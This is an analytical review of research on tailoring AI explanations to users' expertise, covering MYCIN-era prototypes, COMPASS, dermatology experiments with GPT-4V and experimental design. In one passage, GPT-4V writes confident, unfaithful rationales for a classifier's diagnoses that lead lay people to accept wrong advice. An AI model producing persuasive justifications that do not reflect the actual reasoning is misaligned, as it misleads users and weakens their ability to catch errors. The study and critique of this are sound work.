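A system can ask users to rate their own knowledge instead of guessing it, but this helps only if they rate themselves accurately. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied how self-assessment relates to the use of AI advice. They focused on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate their performance because they lack the skill to judge it.

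The experiment's 249 participants, recruited online, answered multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, first alone and then with the AI system's advice. After the first six questions, on which the advice was right four times, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct. This is arguably easier than rating one's expertise from 1 to 10, because it concerns six questions the person has just answered.

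Most of the 124 participants who later received a tutorial in an experiment by He et al. had misjudged their own scores. Fifty had overestimated them, 37 had underestimated them, and 37 had judged them correctly. Across the whole experiment, the people who overestimated their scores made the worst decisions.

| First six questions | Overestimated their score | Judged it correctly | Underestimated it |
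|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 45% | 61% | 72% |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 59% | 69% | 70% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong | 27% | 41% | 67% |

People who overestimated their scores followed the AI less than the others did, but this did not protect them from its errors. When they had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, they kept their own only 27% of the time, compared with 41% for people who judged their scores correctly. That difference was not significant, and the percentages in the last row are rough because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice in these six questions.

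The grouping exaggerates the differences in accuracy. He and colleagues defined overestimation as the estimated score minus the actual score, so people who scored low through bad luck were more likely to count as overestimators, and lucky people as underestimators. The actual score therefore affects both the group and the outcome. Part of the gap between 45% and 72% would appear even if self-assessment did not affect how people used the advice.

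The same problem affects the results of the tutorial. Participants answered four more questions and learned the correct answers, with reasons. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error in estimating their score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 on the next six. The overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which was not significant, while the underestimators' fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done may have made some underestimators feel superior to the AI. Some movement towards the middle would be expected even without the tutorial, because the researchers had selected both groups for being unusually far out the first time.

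Users who overestimate their knowledge are a particular concern for a system that relies on self-ratings. Someone who enters 8 on Wallis and Shortliffe's scale but knows as much as a typical 3 would get an explanation that omits the basic steps. He and colleagues did not tailor anything to people's self-assessments, so their experiment doesn't show how such a person would handle that explanation. It does suggest that a question about kidney function would reveal more about a user's knowledge than a self-rating, although it would take the user longer to answer.

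### Choosing steps by complexity

Wallis and Shortliffe wanted to improve on MYCIN, an earlier program that advised doctors on antibiotics and explained its advice by citing the rules it had used. One rule was to give the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug for a serious bacterial infection, but it did not mention that the two drugs strengthen each other. A specialist would already know this, but a novice could read an accurate account of the program's reasoning and still not understand why the patient needed two drugs.

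Their prototype stores medical knowledge as chains of causes and effects, and gives each concept in a chain a complexity score. It shows the concepts whose scores lie between the user's expertise level and a detail level, which by default is 2 points higher. Concepts below this range are presumably obvious to the user, and those above it are probably too hard. The prototype always includes the two ends of the chain, and when it skips a concept in between, it generates a broader statement that connects the concepts on either side.

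One chain links overactive parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, to kidney stones. A user at level 3 learns that the glands raise blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises from 5 to 7, and the program adds that bone breaks down and calcium in the urine increases. A user at level 7 who asks how the glands break down bone learns about bone-dissolving cells and the signalling molecule that activates them.

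Filtering by complexity alone would sometimes remove an essential idea, so each concept also has an importance score. A high enough score keeps the concept in the explanation, however complex it is. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of biochemical detail, which matters little for understanding most hormone disorders but is central to diseases in which the body cannot store or use sugar properly. The links between concepts also have complexity scores. When two simple concepts have a complicated link, the program adds a short explanation of it.

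People set all these scores by hand when they entered the knowledge, and other experts might have chosen differently. Irandoust describes a study by Rothschild and colleagues in which experts evaluating written critiques disagreed about how much information was appropriate and which points were vital.

Wallis and Shortliffe listed four purposes for explanations: helping developers find errors while building the system, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading users to accept unexpected advice when it is appropriate, and teaching them. In this list, finding errors is mainly a job for developers, and two of the other purposes concern acceptance. A rule that selects the most suitable steps for a user to read may not select the steps that would help them check the advice.

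### A five-step justification of a dose

The same method applies to a hypothetical recommendation of 1,250 mg of vancomycin a day instead of the usual 2,000 mg. The system's full justification has five steps. In this simplified version, the complexity range applies to every step, and only the recommended dose always appears. A patient, at level 1, sees steps scored 1 to 3, while a pharmacist, at level 6, sees steps scored 6 to 8.

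| Step | Complexity | Patient | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The creatinine reading from Monday is 150 µmol/L, which is high. | 6 | Left out | Shown |
| 2. The kidneys are filtering blood at about half the normal rate. | 2 | Shown | Left out |
| 3. Vancomycin leaves the body through the kidneys, so this patient will clear it slowly. | 3 | Shown | Left out |
| 4. On 2,000 mg a day, the predicted exposure is 800 mg·h/L, above the target of 400 to 600. | 8 | Left out | Shown |
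| 5. Exposure is proportional to dose, so 1,250 mg a day would give 500 mg·h/L. | 7 | Left out | Shown |

Exposure here means the drug's concentration in the blood added up over 24 hours. The system might also change the vocabulary and form, giving the patient plain sentences and the pharmacist a small table of figures.

Neither version contains the whole argument. Even the pharmacist's version leaves out the system's estimate of how fast the kidneys are filtering, on the assumption that a pharmacist can work it out from the creatinine. If one of the five steps is wrong, whether a person can see that step depends on which version they receive.

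The selection rule can also have odd effects in the middle of the scale. A nurse at level 4 sees steps with scores from 4 to 6, and only the creatinine reading falls in that range. The nurse gets fewer reasons than either of the others because the chain has few steps of medium difficulty. Asking for more detail would extend the range to 8 and add steps 4 and 5, but never steps 2 and 3.

If the system misjudges what a user knows, it can choose the wrong explanation. With the threshold from the earlier example, it would give the pharmacist's version to 38 people, 14 of them novices. Those novices would see a table of exposures but no statement that the kidneys are the problem.

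### Changing the kind of information

Paris thought Wallis and Shortliffe had concentrated too much on the amount of detail. To find out how writers adapt to their readers, she compared descriptions of the same devices in adult and junior encyclopedias, school textbooks, and two car manuals, one for mechanics and one for beginners. The texts for knowledgeable readers were mostly organised around the device's parts, while those for beginners mostly followed the process by which it works.

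An adult encyclopedia's entry on the telephone lists the receiver and transmitter, then describes the components of each. A junior encyclopedia begins with someone speaking into the transmitter. The sound waves shake a metal disc, which squeezes grains of carbon together and lets more current through, and the current carries the pattern of the voice down the line. Paris explains the difference by arguing that experts can infer how the parts work together, while novices need this explained. She inferred the writers' reasons from the texts, so her evidence is indirect. Junior encyclopedias are also written for children, who differ from adults in other ways besides how much they know about telephones.

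TAILOR gives experts a description of an object's parts and novices a description of the process by which the object works. For people in between, it combines the two. A user who understands disk drives but not telephones could get a description of a disk drive's parts, but of the process by which a telephone works. In the dose example, the patient's version similarly describes a process in the body, while the pharmacist's mostly lists values to compare.

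Fischer and Mastaglio brought user models to critiquing with LISP-CRITIC, which comments on LISP programs. *A User Modelling Approach for computer-based Critiquing*, a thesis that Fischer directed, describes a user model built into a critic for LISP programs. The model was meant to fit the explanation of each piece of advice to the individual, so that people would cooperate better with the critic and learn more from it.

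A critic with such a model can identify the concepts a comment depends on and explain only those the user doesn't know. This is more flexible than choosing between complete explanations written in advance. Suppose the critic recommends replacing several lines of a program with one built-in function. A programmer who knows the function needs only the recommendation. Another may need an explanation of the function, and a beginner may first need to learn about the kind of data it works on. According to Irandoust, Fischer's group also used short comments with links to longer explanations, so users could look up anything they did not understand, even if the system had misjudged what they knew.

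In their framework for machine learning, Schneider and Handali identify three properties of an explanation that a system can personalise. Complexity is the number of elements and the relationships between them. Prioritisation is the choice of which features or examples to show. For example, a program that explains a diagnosis to a paediatrician by comparing past patients could choose children instead of adults. Presentation is the form of the explanation, such as words or logical rules, and numbers or colours. They also propose fairness as a requirement, which could mean giving everyone explanations of the same quality, including how faithfully they match the model's behaviour.

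Schneider and Handali reviewed existing work and found that researchers had hardly ever collected information about a person to improve an explanation. Personalised explanations existed mainly in recommender systems, which already had data about their users because they needed it to make recommendations.

### Language models prompted with a user profile

Rule-based programs could show only the steps that someone had encoded. A developer can now give a language model the system's full reasoning, describe the reader in a prompt and ask for an explanation suited to that reader. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several language models that answers questions about automatically generated plans and adapts its explanations to the user and the context.

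This makes it much easier to change vocabulary and form, but it hides the rule for choosing content. In Wallis and Shortliffe's program, anyone with the complexity scores can calculate which steps a user at level 4 will see. An instruction to write for someone with "minimal technical knowledge" does not specify which steps to drop, and the same prompt may produce a different selection the next time.

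*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal user model to this approach. Its system, COMPASS, explains plans that assign tasks to robots and people, for example on a building site. It recognises three types of reader: experts in AI, experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. For each request, it chooses a level of detail, a tone and a format, then puts these choices into a prompt with the plan and a description of the reader.

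COMPASS treats the user's attention and understanding as hidden. It keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities from the output of a separate predictor, which Vázquez and colleagues assume is available and did not build. They suggest that such a predictor could use task performance, interaction logs, eye movements or heart rate. COMPASS then chooses the combination of options with the highest expected utility. The utility of an option is:

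utility = 5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88

Here r is the estimated chance that users of this type will accept an explanation with the option. COMPASS calculates r by adding 1 to the number of past acceptances and dividing by the total number of responses plus 2. The factor κ is 1 if the option suits the user's state of mind, 0.75 if it partly suits it and 0.5 if it doesn't. The exponent makes an improvement in an unpopular option worth slightly more than the same improvement in a popular one.

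Vázquez and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. AI experts have accepted paragraph explanations 29 times and rejected them 8 times, so r is about 0.77 and the utility is 16.9 if κ is 1. After more feedback, the totals are 34 acceptances and 57 rejections. This lowers r to about 0.38 and the utility to 11.3, so COMPASS gives an expert a step-by-step list instead. When the same expert returns at the end of a long day, the predictor estimates that their attention is low, and COMPASS shortens the explanation to bullet points.

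The formula rewards explanations that people accept, regardless of whether the plan is right or the explanation helped anyone find a fault. If users rejected detailed explanations because they were tiring to read, COMPASS would learn to give less detail, even if that detail exposed bad plans.

In a survey of 32 people (15 AI experts, 4 domain experts and 13 non-experts), participants each rated an explanation written for their type of user. They then chose the detail, tone and format they preferred and rated a new version. For the construction plan, non-experts' ratings of these three qualities rose 16 times, fell 13 times and stayed the same 10 times. AI experts' ratings rose 21 times and fell 10 times, while domain experts' ratings fell more often than they rose. Participants therefore often rated the new version no higher, even though they had just chosen what they wanted. The survey measured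 preferences and reported understanding, but did not test whether participants could detect a wrong plan.

Labels such as "detailed" also meant different things to different people. Nineteen AI or domain experts received a construction explanation written from a prompt that asked for a high level of detail, and 12 described it as a summary. Vázquez and colleagues attribute this to participants having no reference point for what counts as long or short.

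In another survey, the researchers tested whether people could tell which type of reader an explanation was written for. They produced an explanation for every combination of reader, detail, tone and format, 36 for the construction plan and 36 for a farming plan. Five computer scientists who had not taken part in the first survey read all 72 and tried to identify the intended reader. They were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for farming. Random guessing among the three types would be right 33.3% of the time.

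Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, with success rates of 36.7% for construction and 23.3% for farming. Vázquez and colleagues write that texts for AI experts were easier to recognise in both cases, but in their construction figures, texts for domain experts had a higher success rate (55.0%) than texts for AI experts (44.0%). They suggest that technical terms in the plans, such as "Pareto optimality", made many of the texts seem written for AI experts.

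The design of the survey probably contributed. It used every combination, so half of the explanations for non-experts came from prompts that also asked for a formal, technical tone. COMPASS would not normally choose that combination, so its selections might be easier to recognise. All five evaluators also had a background in computer science, so they may have been poor judges of what a reader without one would find simple.

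## How novices and experts respond to the same explanation

Tailoring explanations to people's knowledge is worth the effort only if novices and experts respond differently to the same explanation. If one explanation of a vancomycin dose worked best for both pharmacists and patients, a developer could find it by testing and show it to everyone.

According to Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Arnold and colleagues found that novices were much more likely to follow an expert system's recommendations, while experts first wanted a strong argument from their own field. A study has to include wrong advice to show whether novices and experts also differ in catching errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues did this with lay people, medical students and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August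 2026).

### The dermatology experiments

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first completed a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for telling the two apart by features such as asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours. Each person then judged 12 images with help from an AI model. The researchers sampled the images so that the model was right on 10 and wrong on 2 for every participant, which is close to its normal accuracy.

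The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average, a much harder task. They saw 12 images covering a wide range of skin conditions and typed their top three diagnoses for each. The AI was right on 9.5 of the 12 on average. The researchers also gave this task to 320 medical students to compare people with different amounts of training.

All participants received the AI's diagnosis, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence. Another also saw a heat map of the regions that had contributed to the diagnosis, and a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. The last group read a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of two orders. In the human-first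 order, participants gave their own answer and then revised it after seeing the AI's. In the AI-first order, they saw the AI's diagnosis together with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the diagnosis hidden.

The written explanations differed slightly by audience. For lay people, the researchers asked GPT-4V to explain the diagnosis "to a lay person" and to follow the ABCDE rule. For physicians and students, they asked it to address a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology. The experiments can show how different people respond to a kind of explanation, but not whether fitting the text to its readers helped them, because neither group saw the text written for the other.

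### Larger gains and larger losses for lay people

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% after seeing the AI's advice. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's answers alone to their answers with the AI.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
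| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column follows from the other two, because each person saw 10 images with right advice and 2 with wrong advice. For language-model explanations:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

The same calculation for the diagnosis alone gives about 4.7, which matches the reported 4.8 apart from rounding. The language-model version does better overall because right advice was five times as common as wrong advice.

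Because there were only two options, the detection rate is people's accuracy on the images where the AI's advice was wrong. Xu and colleagues report changes in this rate rather than its level, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that people working alone got 69.7% right on both kinds of image. With the diagnosis alone, they would detect about 55% of wrong advice and reject about 22% of right advice. With a language-model explanation, these figures would fall to about 49% and 17%. Sensitivity would be almost identical, with a d' of 0.91 for the diagnosis alone and 0.92 with the explanation, while the response bias c would move from about −0.33 to −0.50. On these estimates, the explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer but no better at judging whether it was right. The images that the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too, but assuming 50% unaided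 accuracy on those images leads to the same conclusion.

The statistical evidence for this pattern is moderate. The language-model group did not differ significantly from the diagnosis-only group on right advice alone (p = 0.183) or on wrong advice alone (p = 0.108). The gap between the two effects did differ significantly, at 34.5 points with language-model explanations and 23.2 with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.032). However, this was one of three comparisons, as the researchers also tested heat maps and similar images against the diagnosis alone, and the result would not be significant after a strict correction for all three. The direction is at least consistent, because the displays rank in the same order in both columns of the table.

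### When the language-model version gives better decisions

Language-model explanations had larger effects in both directions, so whether they beat the diagnosis alone depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of cases in which it is right, and assume that the effects stay the same whatever p is. The two versions are equally good when:

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) = 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

This simplifies to 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), so p is about 0.58. If the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases, people make more correct decisions with the language-model explanations.

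When the AI is 58% accurate, though, both versions leave people about 1.3 percentage points less accurate than they would be with no AI. The language-model version starts to help when the AI is about 61% accurate, and the diagnosis alone at about 63%. So whenever the AI is accurate enough to help, a developer who compares average accuracy will choose the language-model explanations, even though people catch the fewest errors with them.

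The assumption of constant effects is convenient but doubtful. People who encountered more errors might grow suspicious of the AI. A weaker model would presumably also make mistakes on easier images, where people could spot them more readily.

Across 1,000 images with the same mix of right and wrong advice, the language-model version would produce about 40 more correct decisions than the diagnosis alone where the AI was right, and about 11 fewer where it was wrong. The diagnosis alone is safer if accepting wrong advice does more than 3.7 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

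For skin cancer, AI support reduced lay people's false alarms, but they missed about as many cancers as before. Across all the displays, their accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which was not significant.

### Why the written reasons were persuasive

A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave its answer to GPT-4V with an instruction to explain it from the image. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so its explanations could match that process only by coincidence. They were unfaithful in the sense used earlier, even where they described the skin correctly. The heat maps and similar images at least came from the classifier's own calculations.

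This arrangement produces an argument for whatever diagnosis the classifier gives. In one example, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma. GPT-4V then matched the mole's features to the signs of melanoma, writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described signs that were absent, and more often cited features that were only partly present or hard to make out. A lay person who had just learned the ABCDE rule would recognise the argument and could see some asymmetry in the mole, but would not know how much asymmetry is normal.

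Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis, with only fair to moderate agreement. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 11 points more from language-model text than from heat maps, and about 9 more than from similar images. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was rated highly, they lost 12 points more with language-model text than with heat maps. These are a few of many comparisons, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The results fit the view that people responded to having a readable argument and paid little attention to its quality. Zewe adds in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

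Language-model explanations also weakened the link between users' confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. This undermines a second safeguard, because someone who misjudges a mole may be less likely to see a doctor if they are confident in their judgment.

The wording of the explanations may have exaggerated these effects. Xu and colleagues prompted GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, keep the list short and say nothing else, and they acknowledge that this may have produced a confident tone. An explanation that also mentioned features that counted against the AI's advice might have affected the same readers differently.

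### Physicians' results under wrong advice

Physicians working alone put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three choices in 16.1%. With the AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 points. First-choice accuracy rose by 25.8 points among physicians who saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence, by about 21 with heat maps or similar images, and by 17.7 with language-model explanations. This is the reverse of the lay result, but the gap between the best and worst displays was not significant.

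Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's against it, while a non-expert uses the same explanation to form an opinion.

A simpler possibility is that physicians had little accuracy to lose. Lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a great deal. If physicians were right on 11.5% of the wrong-advice images before seeing the AI, their accuracy could not fall by more than 11.5 points even if they copied every error. They may have started even lower on images that were hard for the AI. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has failed to detect the error, but shows no change in accuracy. The explanation that physicians check the AI against their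 own diagnosis also needs some care, because in about five out of six cases none of the three diagnoses they had in mind was correct.

Physicians also often did not adopt correct advice. After seeing the AI's output, they put the correct diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, while the AI was right in about 80%. They therefore ranked the AI's correct diagnosis first in at most about four in ten of the cases where it was right. If all three of their diagnoses are counted, they included it in at most three-quarters of those cases. Someone who is generally reluctant to accept the AI's diagnosis will reject many of its errors even if they cannot recognise them. Telling reluctance from recognition would require knowing how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses, which cannot be worked out from accuracy alone.

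The confidence ratings are better evidence that physicians could judge the advice. Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 among physicians who read language-model explanations and 0.08 among those without AI support. When the AI was wrong, the confidence of physicians who read these explanations also tracked accuracy better than that of physicians who saw the other displays. Written explanations may therefore have helped physicians know when to doubt themselves, while having the opposite effect on lay people. However, the group was small, with about 26 physicians, as calculated from the correlation of 0.49 and its reported p-value of 0.010.

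### Physicians and medical students on the same task

Lay people and physicians differed in their task as well as their training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore compared physicians with the 320 students, who had diagnosed the same kinds of image with the same kinds of help. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among people with more knowledge of skin disease than among those with less.

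Because the task is so difficult, the definition can count people as deferential even if they ignore the AI. A physician who ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of getting each image right has about a 78% chance (0.885²) of being wrong on both of two wrong-advice images, so most such physicians could count as deferential. For a lay person with a 69.7% chance of being right, the figure is about 9%. A group with a lower share of deferential participants may therefore resist the AI more, or may only be better at diagnosis.

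Before seeing the AI, deferential lay people had been right on 65.8% of images, and other lay people on 72.5%. Xu and colleagues infer that the users who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, but the same difficulty applies here. Part of the gap comes from the definition of deferential, because a skilled person is more likely to end up right on at least one of the images the AI got wrong.

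Physicians and students also answered three short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, such as working out when a patch of mould that doubles daily will cover half a loaf. Each extra point on this test was associated with a share of deferential participants that was 4.4 percentage points lower. Besides training, a habit of checking one's first thought could help people notice a wrong diagnosis, even if they know little about skin.

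In the preprint, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were significantly less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but those with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 were not. This pattern is less consistent than the one in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), which describes resilience as increasing directly with clinical experience. The comparison between students and physicians supports a modest advantage for trained doctors but does not establish a steady rise with further experience.

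### Answering before or after the AI

Seeing the AI's advice before answering, rather than having to answer alone, made first answers more accurate by 5.4 points for lay people and 22.6 points for physicians. Once everyone had seen the advice, final accuracy differed between the groups by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

Equal accuracy could hide a difference in how people handled errors, so the researchers looked at the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, it was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first than in the human-first order. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group that read language-model explanations. In the human-first order, the share of deferential physicians was smallest with those same explanations.

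If this reversal is real, physicians' resistance to written reasons depends on committing to a diagnosis before reading them. They would then resemble the technologists who used AIDA, who could compare its comments with their own work. A physician who reads a fluent argument before examining the image properly may look mainly for the features the text mentions.

The data are too weak to confirm it. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for participants' other characteristics, no difference between the two orders was significant for either lay people or physicians. The 19.0-point increase shrank to 12.1 points (p = 0.150). Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that language-model explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" in physicians, a stronger claim than these figures support. The study's deferential label also has the weakness described above.

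### People who say they know the task

In the dermatology study, researchers could treat a medical qualification as a sign of knowledge. Schaffer and colleagues instead studied what people claimed to know, and their results seem to be the opposite of the dermatology study's.

The 529 participants played a game in which three diners repeatedly eat together and split the bill equally, each ordering either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. In any single round, a player earns more by ordering lobster, whatever the others order. But if everyone orders lobster, each diner gets 13.3 points, compared with 20 if everyone orders a hot dog. The other two diners were simulated and mostly copied the player's previous order, with some random betrayals and acts of forgiveness. Players had about 50 rounds to work out how these diners behaved, and the behaviour changed in each of three games.

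An AI adviser called the Dining Guru recommended a dish to any player who moved the mouse over it. It used only information that the player could also see on the screen. The researchers varied whether it gave explanations, how automated it was and how many errors it made. Before the game, they asked players how familiar they were with games of this type, and they measured actual expertise separately.

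Players who claimed more familiarity said they trusted the adviser more but followed its recommendations less. Explanations persuaded only the people who claimed very little familiarity. However, showing explanations to people who claimed more familiarity led to automation bias, which is excessive trust in an automated system.

These last two findings are hard to reconcile if automation bias means following more advice, since the explanations did not persuade the people who claimed familiarity. But Schaffer and colleagues connect automation bias with awareness, because users stop following the situation themselves when a system gathers and processes the information. On that reading, an explanation could make self-assured players feel they understood the game well enough to stop watching the other diners, without making them follow the adviser more often. They would then be less able to check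 the advice, even though they kept overruling it.

The researchers had predicted that overconfident people would be less prone to automation bias because they would prefer to do the task themselves. A system that gives detailed reasons to anyone who claims to be an expert, on the assumption that experts will scrutinise them, would rely on the same expectation.

### Specialists who gained from explanations

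Explanations sometimes help experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists made decisions with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless cases, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. By contrast, the physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues did best without explanations, though not significantly so.

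The dermatologists varied a good deal around the average. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. A system that classified them all as experts and gave them the same explanation would therefore have suited some and hindered others, although some of the individual changes are presumably due to chance. The averages also combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show how often the dermatologists detected wrong advice.

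### Where the results conflict and why

These studies seem to disagree about whether expertise protects people from wrong advice. Physicians' accuracy held up when the advice was wrong, while players who claimed to know the game became more prone to automation bias. The results probably differ partly because the studies defined expertise differently. Physicians spend years learning what skin diseases look like, whereas someone who claims to know the Prisoner's Dilemma may be a game theorist or may have heard of it once. People often misjudge their own skill, so a group of self-described experts will include both knowledgeable and overconfident players. An explanation that gives a knowledgeable player something to check may only reassure an overconfident one.

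People can also fail in different ways depending on the task. Lay people had two options and a rule they had learned minutes earlier, so an argument that cited the rule could easily change their answer. Physicians had hundreds of possible diagnoses and were usually wrong before they saw any advice. In the dining game, players made about 150 decisions with all the relevant information on the screen, so their performance depended heavily on whether they kept paying attention. An explanation can mislead people by making a false argument in a task with 12 images, or because they become bored or complacent in one with 150 rounds. Training in the subject should protect people better against false arguments than against boredom or complacency.

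The effect of format is harder to assess, because the task and the participants also differed between these experiments. Dermatologists gained from explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, and primary care physicians gained least from GPT-4V's bullet points. This fits Arnold's finding that experts want an argument from their own field. It fits equally well with the idea that specialists can evaluate explanations that primary care physicians cannot, whatever the format.

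The best way to separate these influences is to give people with different levels of expertise the same task, advice and explanations. The dermatology study's comparison of physicians with students comes closest to this. Morrison and colleagues also took expertise into account within a single task, in a bird identification experiment with 136 participants, and found that it affected how people relied on the AI. However, they mainly studied wrong explanations rather than wrong advice.

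For a developer, the most reliable result is the one about lay people, and it shows how tailoring could go wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that giving everyone the same explanation could be hazardous and that systems should adapt to the user's expertise. A developer who followed that advice by giving each group the display that raised its average accuracy most would show physicians the diagnosis alone and lay people the language-model explanation. But that explanation lowered lay people's accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that similar images might suit lay people better because they invite active comparison. In this experiment, however, wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy least when they saw the diagnosis alone, by 14.6 points compared with 17.0 with similar images.

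## Whether tailoring itself improves error detection

Tailoring explanations improves error detection only if different versions work best for different groups. Suppose pharmacists reject 60% of wrong vancomycin doses and patients reject 40% when both see the same explanation. This difference alone doesn't show that the groups need different explanations. If a second version raised the rates to 70% and 50% without causing more false rejections, the developer should give it to everyone. Tailoring would help if the second version instead raised the pharmacists' rate to 70% but lowered the patients' to 30%.

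### Tailored, generic and mismatched explanations

An experiment on this question needs three groups. One gets explanations the system tailored to them, one gets a generic explanation that is the same for everyone, and one gets explanations tailored to someone else, such as a patient's version given to a pharmacist. Comparing tailored with generic explanations shows whether tailoring improves error detection. Comparing tailored with mismatched explanations shows whether any improvement comes from the fit between explanation and reader. If the tailored versions were simply better written than the generic one, the mismatched versions would also outperform it.

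The mismatched group also shows what happens when the user model is wrong, which will be common in practice. Conati, Verbert and colleagues, in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, report preliminary results in which eye-tracking data predicted students' reading proficiency with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds. A system that used this prediction to choose between two versions would give 32% of students the wrong one. Suppose the right version raised the detection rate by 10 percentage points compared with a generic explanation, and the wrong version lowered it by L points. The average change would be:

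0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × L

Tailoring would do more harm than good if L were above about 21, and a developer who never tested mismatched explanations would not know the value of L.

The experimenters also need to score responses to right and wrong advice separately, because tailoring might only make people follow advice more often. The fuller displays that Mishra and colleagues tested had that effect.

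Very few experiments resemble this design. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, knew of only two earlier projects that had designed and tested personalised explanations of an AI system's behaviour. They also describe a study by Kim and colleagues of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients and clinicians each saw explanations at two levels of detail. Patients preferred less detail and clinicians preferred more. Showing every version to every group is therefore practical, but the study recorded only preferences, not whether anyone caught an error.

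*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports results separately for right and wrong advice, and for people with and without experience of AI. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and differed from a participant's first choice, text explanations led inexperienced people to switch to it 73.3% of the time, but experienced people only 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled experienced people most, at 59.0%. This pattern could justify tailoring, with text for experienced users and something else for the rest. However, text was also the most convincing format for inexperienced people when the AI was right, so a developer who tested only correct advice might have given it to them. The pattern is a reason to test such a rule on new people, but it does not show that the rule works, because the system did not choose explanations to suit the user.

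### Experiments that adapted an explanation

Four experiments adapted something to the individual. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) and *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured how often people accepted wrong advice. Bahel and colleagues measured learning, and *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) used a task with no wrong answer.

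| Experiment | What the system adapted | What it adapted to | Separate score for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | The type of explanation | The user's preferences and performance | Yes |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Whether to explain, and whether to argue for or against the advice | The trust the user had just reported | Yes |
| Bahel and colleagues | How the explanation appeared on screen | Two personality traits | No |
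| Rahman and colleagues | The framing of the arguments, and the style of conversation | The user's background and values, and personality | No |

Participants in the experiments by Silva and colleagues directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the time, it suggested the opposite of the best direction and gave a flawed explanation. Participants had learned to recognise the flaws. For example, if an explanation referred to the weather, the suggestion was wrong.

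In the first study, 30 people used all three types. They preferred sentences and made fewer mistakes with them, but individuals did not always prefer the type they performed best with. This is a problem for systems such as COMPASS that learn from acceptance.

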